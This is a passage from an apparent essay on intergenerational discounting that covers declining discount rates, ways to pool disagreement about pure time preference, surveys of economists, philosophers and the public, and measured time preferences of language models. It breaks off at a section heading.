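American guidance at the time called for constant rates of 3 and 7 percent, with an optional lower rate for projects that affect future generations. The panel objected that this could give different weights to benefits that arrive in the same year. In a 2010 analysis of fuel-economy standards, for example, officials discounted climate benefits at a lower rate than fuel savings. A declining schedule avoids this inconsistency because its rate depends only on when a benefit arrives.

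The panel was more cautious about the numbers. The yearly rate falls from 4 to 2 percent within a century if interest rates drift without returning to an average, but the same fall takes three hundred years if they tend to return to one. A declining schedule also has a drawback, because officials who restart it later may reverse plans made today.

The panel also could not agree on the level from which the rate should decline. Many members, but not all, thought δ should be zero apart from an allowance for extinction. Some wanted to estimate η from financial markets, while others replied that investors' choices reveal little about trade-offs between generations. Government decisions do not settle η either, since British income taxes give conflicting values and decisions about development aid imply only 0.7.

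A further weakness of averaging present values is that the same odds produce a rising rate, rather than a falling one, if the analyst averages future values instead. A dollar invested today would be worth $2.72 in a century at 1 percent and about $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is about $550, equivalent to a return of 6.3 percent, and this equivalent return rises towards 7 percent as the horizon lengthens.

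The two calculations conflict because both leave out how much an extra dollar would matter to people in each future. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) showed that no standard social preferences support averaging present values in general. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that this method was "less theoretically elegant" than the Ramsey approach, and noted that it is consistent with maximising welfare when η is 1. The Ramsey approach avoids the conflict because it starts from what people consume in each possible future. It therefore provides the stronger argument for a declining rate, although the bond data are easier to work with.

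### Forecasts and value judgments

All of this concerns uncertainty about facts, such as the future path of interest rates or growth, which people living in 2126 will be able to look up. Waiting will not reveal the correct value of δ in the same way.

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the averaging method to economists' opinions. He asked them which real interest rate they would use for projects to limit climate change and received 2,160 answers, with an average of about 4 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. He converted each answer into a discount factor and averaged the factors. The method is named after the gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, which closely fitted the answers. The name is unrelated to the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning.

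Every economist in the survey recommended a constant rate, but Weitzman summarised the combined result as a schedule of falling yearly rates: 4 percent for the first 5 years, 3 percent up to year 25, 2 percent up to year 75, 1 percent up to year 300 and zero after that. On this schedule, $1 million in a century is worth about $129,000 today, seven times its value at a constant 4 percent.

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, objected that the right way to combine the answers depends on what the economists meant by them. The words "interest rate" in the question suggest a forecast of market returns, but the reference to climate change may have led some economists to give an ethical judgment instead.

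If the answers are forecasts, they are all estimates of the same unknown number, and their errors tend to cancel out. A planner with many independent forecasts should be fairly confident that the true rate is close to their average. When the forecasts are unbiased and equally reliable, the rate for a benefit t years away is

average forecast − ½ × s² × t/n

where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts and n is how many there are. With s at 3 percentage points and t at 100 years, twelve independent forecasts reduce the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and 2,160 reduce it by about 0.002. The schedule is then almost flat.

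If economists' answers are ethical judgments, there is no error to cancel out. Surveying another thousand economists would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not shrink it. Averaging the discount factors could then be reasonable, and the resulting rate would fall steeply over longer horizons.

Economists often share data and theories, so their forecasts are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also treated the whole survey as equivalent to twelve independent forecasts. Even then, the discount rate for a benefit 400 years away was 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. The social cost of carbon was about $5 per ton of carbon if the survey answers were treated as forecasts and about $16 if they were treated as ethical judgments. The choice also affected shorter projects. The estimated benefits of the first phase of High Speed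 2, a British railway, were £12.9 billion under one reading and £21 billion under the other.

The objection seems right, and Arrow's panel also said that the two kinds of disagreement need different treatment. Many answers probably contain both. An economist who recommends 4 percent may have combined a moral view about δ with a forecast of growth. An analyst should ask about the components separately, combine the forecasts as forecasts, and pool ethical views, if at all, only for δ and the ethical part of η.

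Even for ethical judgments, averaging discount factors is only one option. Freeman and Groom note that if people voted on the rate, several plausible voting systems, including majority rule, would select the median answer. The median is a single rate that would not decline over time.

### Pooling different values of δ

Heal and Antony Millner proposed a method for handling disagreement about δ alone. In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy* (2014), they compare choosing δ to taking a position on abortion or the death penalty, where reasonable people can differ. They think an economist should represent the range of views instead of imposing one.

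Their method imagines a planner who divides the world's consumption among people with different values of δ. The planner looks for an efficient division, meaning one that cannot make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Impatient people receive more of their consumption early and patient people receive more of theirs later. The group as a whole then behaves as if it had a single δ, equal to a weighted average of its members' values. At time t, the weight on person i is proportional to

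(wᵢ × e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η)

where wᵢ is the share of the population that holds person i's view.

Suppose half the population has Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, the other half has Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, and η is 2. The group's δ starts at the ordinary average, 0.8 percent. After a century, the patient half receives two-thirds of all consumption, and the group's δ has fallen to about 0.56 percent. It falls to about 0.25 percent after three centuries and eventually approaches 0.1 percent. In an earlier paper, *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner found that the group's δ must approach the lowest value in the population under much more general conditions.

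Heal and Millner tested the method in a version of Nordhaus's DICE model that used the Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions about the economy and climate. For every η between 1 and 3, the pooled δ gave a social cost of carbon between those given by Stern's δ and Nordhaus's. This is a compromise, but it depends on the equal weights, which they chose for illustration. The model also treats δ as a preference about when to consume, whereas someone who defends a δ of zero on moral grounds may not want to consume later themselves.

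A simpler compromise would fix δ at 0.8 percent forever, but this can reject a project that everyone supports. For example, a project might add 18 units of welfare now, take away 90 in a century and add 100 in two centuries. Its total value is about +18 at Stern's δ and +3 at Nordhaus's, so both would approve it, but at 0.8 percent its value is about −2. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) describes this conflict between constant discounting and respect for unanimous preferences as widely recognised. A weighted sum of everyone's valuations respects unanimity, because it is positive whenever all the valuations are positive, but it produces a declining δ.

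Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, apply such a sum to rival ethical theories, which avoids having to imagine dividing up consumption. The sum requires a common scale. On Stern's δ, an endless stream of one unit of welfare a year is worth 1,000 units, and on Nordhaus's it is worth about 67. Equal weights therefore give Stern's view far more influence over the total. In one calculation, Millner and Heal correct for this by making each view's weight proportional to its δ.

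With that correction, Nordhaus's view starts with fifteen times the weight of Stern's, and Stern's becomes more influential only after about 190 years. The lowest δ still dominates eventually, but the correction delays this. Oddly, a person with a δ of exactly zero would get no weight at all.

### Minimising the largest regret

Every method of averaging needs weights, and a planner may have no good basis for choosing them. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) uses a rule that needs no weights. A policy's regret at a given discount rate is how much worse it does than the best policy for that rate. The planner finds each policy's largest regret across all the rates under consideration, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

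Suppose a sea wall costs $150 and prevents $1,000 of damage a century from now. If the right rate is 7 percent, the benefit is worth 91 cents today, and building the wall wastes about $149. If the right rate is 1 percent, the benefit is worth $368, and not building the wall loses $218. The rule favors building. In this simple case, it favors any wall that costs less than $184, the same cutoff as averaging with equal odds.

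The two methods give different answers when opinion is lopsided. If 95 percent of people favour a rate of 7 percent and 5 percent favour 1 percent, the wall is worth building under averaging only if it costs less than about $19. Under the regret rule the limit is still $184, because the number of people who hold each view doesn't affect the result.

DeCanio and colleagues considered seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, and six climate models. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each of the 42 combinations, added a policy of doing nothing, and compared the regrets of all 43 policies. The comparison supported a rate of about 2 percent. For most of their assumptions about costs and damage, the resulting policy kept temperatures less than 2°C above their early twentieth-century level.

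That 2 percent depends on which rates the planner includes. In the sea wall example, adding a rate of 0.1 percent would raise the limit from $184 to about $453, even if only one person defended that rate. Low rates also produce larger present values, and therefore larger regrets, so the rule favors them whether or not anyone has argued for them. The rule is useful to a planner who can agree with others on a reasonable range of rates but not on how to weight the rates within it.

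Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a more flexible cautious rule. Their planner values a policy at every discount rate, adds a penalty to the results from rates that seem less credible, and judges the policy by the lowest total. If none of the credible rates has a penalty, the planner uses the one that gives the policy its lowest value. The rule does not consistently favour the future, because the worst rate depends on the policy. It is a high rate for a sea wall, since that makes the benefits small, and a low rate for a leaking waste dump, since that makes the later harm large. The planner will therefore be slow to approve either one.

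### AI systems trained on many people's preferences

These methods also matter when developers train an AI system on the preferences of many people. Suppose the training in effect averages how strongly each person values an outcome, and that 99 percent of people discount at 7 percent a year and the other 1 percent discount at 1 percent. The impatient majority will dominate choices about the next few decades, but the patient minority will account for more than half of the total weight after about 77 years and more than 99.9 percent after 200. If the system chooses between a benefit in 200 years and a larger one in 300, it will choose almost exactly as the patient people would.

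*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (Brody and Hughston, 2013) gives a short proof that when a finite number of people each discount at a constant rate, the average of their discount factors eventually falls at the lowest of those rates. The number of people with the lowest rate affects when this happens but not whether it does.

The patient people have less power over choices between the present and the far future. They would pay about $135,000 today for $1 million in 200 years, while the others would pay less than a dollar. The average is about $1,350, so the system would spend a hundredth of what the patient group wants, but more than a thousand times what the benefit is worth to the majority.

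Other ways of training would give a different result. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. In this example, 99 out of 100 people would choose $1,000 now over $1 million in 200 years. A system trained to match the most common choice would also choose the $1,000, while one that averaged people's valuations would choose the $1 million. Developers could therefore decide how much weight to give patient people without realising it.

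If the disagreement is ethical, the influence of patient people over distant choices seems acceptable. To someone who discounts at 7 percent, a dollar a year forever, starting in 200 years, is worth about a thousandth of a cent today. By their own standards, that person loses almost nothing if others decide how to divide benefits among the generations after that. Using the median rate would shift that decision from people who care about it to people who hardly do.

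The same influence is a flaw if the lowest rate is a mistake. The answers to Weitzman's survey ranged from −3 to 27 percent. In a plain average of the discount factors, a single answer of −3 percent among 2,160 would make a benefit 256 years away count for more than the same benefit today. Weitzman's gamma curve avoided this because it allows only positive rates. An AI developer who averages people's valuations would need a similar safeguard against careless answers and against people who report extreme rates to gain influence.

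Low rates can also come from pessimistic forecasts. Someone who expects no growth may discount money at 1 percent while having the same δ as everyone else. Evidence about growth should correct that forecast, but averaging would let it largely determine how the far future is valued. Developers can reduce this problem by asking people how they weigh welfare at different dates and taking growth from a separate forecast.

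Spending by people alive today needs more justification than choices among distant generations, because the majority would notice the cost it bears. In the example, the system would spend $1,350, mostly from impatient people, on something those people value at less than a dollar. Averaging preferences can justify this only if the strength of the minority's concern is a good enough reason to make the majority pay.

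## What surveys of economists, philosophers and the public found

Pooling opinions about discounting requires knowing both what people think and why. Weitzman's survey recorded only a rate from each economist, with a median of 3 percent, so it could not separate forecasts from ethical judgments. Later surveys had separate questions for the two.

### Economists who study discounting

For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues identified 627 economists who had published on social discounting in 103 leading journals since 2000. In 2014, 197 of them took part in the survey, and 185 gave numerical answers.

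The survey asked economists to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations. The economists gave worldwide averages, over more than a century, for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate. They also recommended a discount rate, gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and divided 100 points between justice towards future generations and expected returns on financial assets. The recommended rate was for benefits already adjusted for risk, so it is comparable with the return on safe bonds, not shares.

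The economists' median recommended discount rate was 2 percent and the mean was 2.27 percent, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent. More economists accepted a rate of 2 percent than any other rate, with 77 percent finding it acceptable. Stern's rate of 1.4 percent was acceptable to 58 percent. Only 31 percent accepted 4.5 percent, the long-run rate that Drupp and colleagues take from Nordhaus's 2008 work.

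The survey also found that 92 percent of respondents would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. That range still allows large disagreement, because a benefit a century away is worth about seven times as much at 1 percent as at 3 percent.

The economists disagreed most about the rate of pure time preference, δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less, but the median was 0.5 percent, the mean was 1.1 percent and the highest answer was 8 percent. These answers contradict the IPCC's 2014 statement that experts broadly agreed on a δ of zero or nearly zero.

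Most economists combined the prescriptive and descriptive approaches, with 80 percent giving some points to both justice and market returns. Another 14 percent relied on justice alone, and 5 percent on market returns alone. On average, economists gave justice 61.5 of the 100 points. The statistical pattern implies that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a discount rate about 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

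Most of the economists did not follow the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's δ, η and growth forecast into the formula, the result matched that person's recommended rate in only 36 cases. The formula gave 3.48 percent on average, 1.2 percentage points more than the economists recommended. Some said they had lowered their rate because growth is uncertain. Others expected nature to become scarcer and therefore more valuable, and their rates were about a percentage point lower than other respondents'. An analyst who put these experts' values of δ and η into the formula without accounting for their reservations about it would often get a rate that the experts would not recommend.

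More than two-thirds of the 627 economists gave no numbers at first, so the results could be biased. To check, the researchers contacted 60 randomly chosen non-respondents. Fourteen supplied figures, averaging 2.02 percent, close to the main result. Europeans were more likely to reply and recommended lower rates, 1.91 percent on average against 2.60 percent elsewhere, which may have lowered the overall mean slightly. Among eleven economists from the Environmental Protection Agency's 2011 panel, the median was 3 percent.

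Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) point out in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* that interest rates and growth expectations had fallen a long way by 2014, and that this survey specified a risk-free rate while Weitzman's did not. The difference between the two surveys therefore doesn't show that economists came to care more about the future.

### Economists in general

Gollier and his co-authors ran their own survey in February and March 2021. They wrote to 5,392 economists from the top tenth of a worldwide publication ranking, and 663 completed the questionnaire. Most were not specialists. On average, they rated their familiarity with social discounting at about 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

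Nearly three-quarters of respondents said the discount rate should depend on a project's risk. For benefits ten years away, this group recommended average rates of 3.38 percent for railways and 2.79 percent for hospitals, and put the risk-free rate at 2.30 percent on average. Their average for climate damage was 2.28 percent.

A higher rate for railways makes sense because, like toll roads, they are most useful when the economy is doing well. But the economists added only about 1.1 points, while shares in 16 countries returned about 6 points a year more than short-term government debt between 1870 and 2015. The rate they recommended for hospitals is even harder to explain, because in American data the value that hospitals produce tends to rise when the economy shrinks. That would justify a rate below the risk-free one, but the average recommendation was above it. Many economists therefore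 accept the reason markets discount risky projects more heavily, but not the size of the adjustment.

### Philosophers

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the 2014 questions. Of the 46 philosophers they identified with relevant publications, 29 replied between October 2016 and April 2017, but only 15 gave any numbers and only 11 recommended a discount rate.

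| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median recommended discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Median growth forecast | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Median forecast of the risk-free interest rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Mean weight on ethical considerations | 61.5% | 78.5% |

The philosophers' δ of 0.075 percent is the median for the ten who gave both δ and η. Fourteen gave a δ, and their median was zero, which nine of them chose.

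All but one of the eleven philosophers found 2 percent acceptable. Philosophers favoured a lower δ than economists and put more weight on ethics, and both differences were statistically significant. They also favoured a higher η, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that philosophers in general prefer a higher η than economists do.

### Why different values give the same rate

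The two groups' median values of δ and η lead to almost the same discount rate because the differences cancel out. With growth g in percent, the Ramsey rule gives:

- economists: 0.5 + 1 × g
- philosophers: 0.075 + 1.25 × g

The philosophers' lower δ reduces the discount rate by 0.425 percentage points, and their higher η raises it by 0.25 points for each percentage point of growth. These effects cancel when growth is 1.7 percent a year, the economists' mean forecast, and both formulas then give 2.2 percent. With slower growth the philosophers' rate would be lower than the economists', and with faster growth it would be higher.

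Nesje and colleagues put both pairs of values into an updated version of DICE with newer climate science and damage estimates. The social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 per tonne of carbon dioxide with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

However, none of the philosophers chose that pair of values, which combines their median δ with their median η. The researchers also ran the model for each expert and took the median result, which was $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists, with 1.8°C of warming. By this method, the two professions still agree, but on a carbon price roughly half as high. The median result for philosophers came from three people who each chose a δ of zero and an η of 2, which at 1.7 percent growth gives a discount rate of 3.4 percent. Individual philosophers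 disagreed much more than the medians suggest. With the values that four of the ten chose, the best policy would let warming reach 2°C or more by the end of the century.

The different reasons also matter for projects that help people who stay poor, because two advisers who agree on 2.2 percent for an average project could disagree about these. Suppose a flood in a century will hurt people who are no richer than today's taxpayers. An analyst who adjusts for the victims' own wealth would discount the damage only at δ. The damage would then get 93 percent of its full weight at the philosophers' median δ and 61 percent at the economists'.

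The philosophers' medians are also close to the values the Environmental Protection Agency derived from bond yields, a δ of 0.20 percent and an η of 1.24. Nesje and colleagues found little support in either profession for the agency's purely market-based method, even though experts broadly supported the resulting numbers. This agreement could easily be temporary, because a rise in bond yields would change the agency's values but would give a philosopher who set δ to zero on moral grounds no reason to change it.

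### Why half the philosophers gave no numbers

Nearly all the philosophers who replied wrote comments, and many of them objected to the formula itself. Several thought it left out rights, duties, and inequality among people alive at the same time. One wanted to replace discount rates with a "sustainability index" based on environmental conditions and available resources. Economists also had reservations, but they usually proposed technical additions to the formula, such as better ways to treat uncertainty.

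A median can hide moral distinctions that some respondents made in their comments. One philosopher recommended an η of zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. If δ is zero and growth is 1.7 percent, climate damage would be discounted at 0 percent and other effects at about 2.6 percent. Another philosopher appealed to the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to defend a positive δ that falls to zero over a few generations, a view close to the kinship discounting that Mogensen defends.

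Among those who replied, 94 percent of economists gave numbers but only 52 percent of philosophers did. The philosophers' median of 2.4 percent comes from eleven people who were willing to answer in the economists' terms. If the others gave no numbers because they think no single rate can express what people owe to later generations, the median leaves out the formula's strongest critics. The researchers invited ten more philosophers after a new search in 2019, but none took part.

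Even some of those who gave a number may have based it on market rates. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier version of the study, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues report that half the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27 percent of economists. The sample of philosophers was small, so this could be a coincidence, but it is odd for a group that puts so much weight on ethics.

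### How the public weighs future lives

Experts may think about the future differently from other people. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) notes, for example, that economists may be more financially literate than the general population.

The best-known American study of the public's views, *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), surveyed about 3,000 households. In a typical question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers and dates, the researchers estimated how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

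| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.2% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

These rates apply to lives, not money, so they are closer to δ than to the social discount rate. Even the lowest is far above the zero that most of the philosophers chose. When the delay was a century, 47 percent of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. About 10 percent would rather save fewer people in the future than more people today.

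The reasons people gave suggest that many had grounds for choosing the present other than valuing later lives less. The researchers asked people in the Washington area who had always chosen to save lives now why they had done so. About 31 percent said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. These people may have doubted that the later programme would make the promised difference. Another 32 percent said that people should live day by day, which sounds much more like pure time preference. The survey's discount rates combine all these attitudes, so they probably overstate δ.

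Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of the choice between present and future lives. The results varied widely, and many versions revealed no preference for the present generation. *Does Society Want Policies That Benefit Future Generations?* (Cambridge University Press) reports that when an American study asked about generations instead of dates, most people chose to share the benefits equally among them.

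A developer training an AI system on the public's view of future lives could therefore end up with a δ of nearly 4 percent or of zero, depending on the wording of the survey question. The developer would at least need to tell respondents that the later lives will certainly be saved, and check whether they believe it.

Support for real policies is also hard to interpret. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) suggest that the slow response to climate change may reflect doubts about whether climate policies work, rather than indifference to the people they would help. A voter who opposes a carbon tax because they doubt it would work could have a δ of zero.

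### What researchers assume in practice

Published research often leaves these disagreements out. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, reviewed 515 studies that made original estimates of the social cost of carbon. In the 2000s, about 60 percent of such studies reported results for more than one discount rate. Roughly half of those published between 2015 and 2025 used a single rate, so readers could not see how much the estimate depended on it. In one set of estimates that the review cites, lowering the rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent raised the average cost from $80 to $308 per tonne.

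The review also found that researchers apply η selectively. Analysts can use η for equity weighting as well as discounting, so that a dollar of damage counts for more when it falls on someone poor. Almost 40 percent of the studies published between 2000 and 2005 used equity weights, but fewer than 5 percent of those published between 2020 and 2025 did. The weights can increase the social cost of carbon as much as eightfold.

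Most recent studies give less weight to a dollar of damage if the victims live in a richer future, but don't give it more weight if they live in a poor country today. Researchers sometimes defend this with the Kaldor-Hicks test. Others argue that inequality over time is a separate matter from inequality between countries and needs its own number. Zito Guerriero and colleagues accept that this position is possible but find that empirical studies rarely argue for it.

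Someone who chooses a high η out of concern for inequality presumably wants to help poor people now and to ask them to sacrifice less for richer descendants. DICE uses average world consumption, so it includes only the second concern, which lowers the carbon price. If DICE had used equity weights, the philosophers' values would probably have given a carbon price well above $219.

### From expert opinion to the right rate

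Surveys are more useful for growth forecasts, which can be checked against later data, than for values of δ. Nine of fourteen philosophers chose zero, which is some evidence for that value if each weighed the arguments carefully and independently. But people who publish on discounting have mostly read the same few authors, and some may have taken up the subject because they already objected to discounting future welfare.

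In response to doubts about specialists' expertise, Drupp and colleagues argue that specialists have at least spent far longer on these questions than other people. That is a good reason to listen to specialists' arguments, but it doesn't settle whether they should make the decision. This argument also applies less clearly to economists' moral views than to their forecasts.

Drupp and colleagues suggest a long-term rate of 2 percent because more experts find it acceptable than any other rate. That recommendation needs a further premise, such as that a government should choose the rate the fewest experts reject. This may be a sensible way to settle a dispute, but it is a principle about compromise, not about what people owe to later generations. An economist who thinks 1 percent is correct can still mark 2 percent as acceptable, even though a benefit a century away counts for little more than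 a third as much at 2 percent as at 1 percent.

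## The time preferences measured in language models

People already ask language models when to spend and when to wait, usually without telling them which discount rate to use. The rates researchers have inferred from the models' choices differ between models, and sometimes between tests of the same model.

### Money now or more money later

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120. The study asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

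They then found the yearly interest rate that best fit each model's choices. For example, a model that discounts at 5 percent should take the $100 over $105 in a year, but wait for $106. The reliability score measures how closely a model's choices follow such a sharp switch, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Overall yearly rate | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
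|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |

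Of the 16 models, GPT-5 mini had the lowest overall discount rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest, with a median of 5.7 percent. The smallest payment for which the model would wait five years was about $122 for GPT-5 mini and about $188 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but one model had a reliability score of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to be more consistent.

To check whether small changes in the prompt affected the rate, Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names and repeated the test on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the implied rate, and the name had no significant effect. A user who switches assistants may therefore get a different discount rate without knowing it. But a new name is such a small change that the test does not show whether a model keeps the same rate when the amounts, wording or subject change, and they leave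 open how far the rates carry over to other contexts.

The 15 models in this part of the study could also apply a discount rate specified in the prompt. For rates between 1 and 20 percent, they made the right choice 94 to 100 percent of the time, even though the amounts were close to the point where the right choice switches. A model's default rate therefore matters most when nobody specifies one.

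### Whether the rate falls with the delay

People tend to discount future rewards along a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), and a 2025 experiment found the same pattern in GPT-4o. The model chose between $1,000 now and sums of up to $30,000 after one to 60 months, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices much better than an exponential one. The hyperbolic curve also fitted the choices of more capable models more closely, although the main analysis excluded models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

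The EconEvals results fit this pattern less well. On a hyperbolic curve, the average yearly rate falls as the delay gets longer. The rate fell at every step only for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 12 of the 16 models had a higher rate at five years than at one year, though some differences were small.

Many models did have their highest rate at one month, but Fish and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that waiting for a payment is a nuisance. If a model treats the nuisance as costing $1, this adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate for a one-month delay and only 0.2 points for a five-year delay. GPT-4o's results are close to what a constant rate of 5.5 percent plus a fixed cost of 60 cents would give, which is 12.7 percent at one month, 6.1 percent at one year and 5.6 percent at five years. A hyperbolic curve that matched the one-month figure would give 9.9 percent at five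 years, well above the measured 6 percent.

These drawbacks of waiting also appear in Gemini 3 Pro Preview's written reasoning. In one of 20 trials, the model chose $100 now over $105 in a month, on the grounds that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 was too little to be worth the trouble. None of these reasons reflects pure time preference, δ.

### Different questions, different rates

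In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Their estimates of k, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve, were three to eight times lower for language models than for people. By these estimates, money a year away keeps about 63 percent of its value for Claude and Gemini, 52 percent for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, and 17 percent for the human comparison group. Tests of earlier models, published in 2024, had suggested that those models discounted more steeply than people.

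Keeping 63 percent of value after a year means a yearly discount rate of about 46 percent, roughly four times the highest overall rate in EconEvals. Claude and Gemini therefore look patient compared with people who answer the same questionnaire, but very impatient by the standard of bond market rates. The questionnaire uses small sums and delays of days or months, so a small fixed cost of waiting could explain some of the gap.

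The comparison with people also depends on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the same questions to two Qwen models again, but raised the later sum to as much as 20 times the immediate one to see when the choice changed. For Qwen3-4B, the median k was 0.018, compared with 0.0025 on the standard questionnaire and 0.013 for people. When the prompt asked it to reason in writing, the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In another case it reasoned in favor of taking the money immediately but then chose to wait. The same model can therefore appear more or less patient than people, and it may have no stable rate to measure.

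Larger models and better reasoning reduce this problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models follow the basic rules of consistent choice more closely when their built-in "thinking" mode is on. Asking a small model to explain itself evidently does not replace that mode. But even the thinking models showed what the paper calls "a limited representation of monetary depreciation".

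*AI Financial Advice* (2026) fitted a standard economic model to language models' recommendations on how much to save and how much to hold in shares over a lifetime. The best fit had a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which implies a negative discount rate. Someone with that factor who was equally well off in both years would slightly prefer $97 of spending next year to $100 now. But 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and 34 percent of the recommended amounts were multiples of $5,000, so the advice probably reflects rules of thumb about prudent saving more than any preference for later consumption.

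Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could account for a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. If the prompt says that only results within two years matter, the $20,000 is the correct choice. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time when the deadline was one to five years away. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose correctly only about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first.

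Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 88 percent of the time. These choices fit the EconEvals rates, because waiting for $100,000 is worthwhile at any rate below about 17 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time when that option came second and 17 percent when it came first, so the model's average of 55 percent is almost no evidence of its time preference.

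The deadline test covered newer models than EconEvals did but did not estimate a yearly rate for them. Developers have since released still newer models, and there seem to be no published estimates for those.

### Changing a model's time preference

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested whether a general instruction to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" changes a model's choices. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded clearly. Both also became more patient when the prompt cast them as a finance minister and less patient when it described a national disaster. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and its answers were so scattered that the paper compared it to a random number generator.

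EconEvals used the same version of GPT-4o and found it fairly consistent. The difference may come from the questions. Mazyaki and colleagues used choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting for the extra cent earns about 67 percent a year, so a model with any of the overall rates in EconEvals should wait. The stakes were trivial, and the models had to reply with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out its reasoning first. When EconEvals specified an interest rate, GPT-4o chose correctly 98 percent of the time. A developer who wants a particular time preference should therefore specify a numerical rate instead of asking for long-term thinking.

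Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a more direct method, changing the internal calculations of the newer version of Qwen3-4B. They swapped parts of its internal activity between runs that led to different choices. This and several other methods showed that the later layers had the most influence on whether the model chose the sooner or later option. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one of these layers. This raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times and shifted the model's open-ended advice from emergency measures towards strategy. A stronger adjustment made its writing worse.

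The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, and it comes from one small model that often failed the deadline test. The adjustment also makes long-term answers more likely in general, but it doesn't set a specific discount rate, such as 2 percent.

### What choices about money reveal

The EconEvals rates are closer to market returns than to estimates of δ. A good adviser helping a user choose between $100 now and $110 next year should consider what the user could earn by investing the $100. The sums are also not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the median rate of 5.7 percent is about 3.7 percent after inflation, between typical returns on safe bonds and on shares. A model could use that rate for a user's money and still give a death in 2126 the same weight as a death today.

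Extending these rates to the distant future would also be a mistake, because the longest delay in the test was five years and the models were choosing for one person who would receive the money either way. At GPT-5 mini's overall rate, $1 million in a century would be worth about $22,000 today, and at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's it would be worth about $11.

### Testing how models weigh future lives

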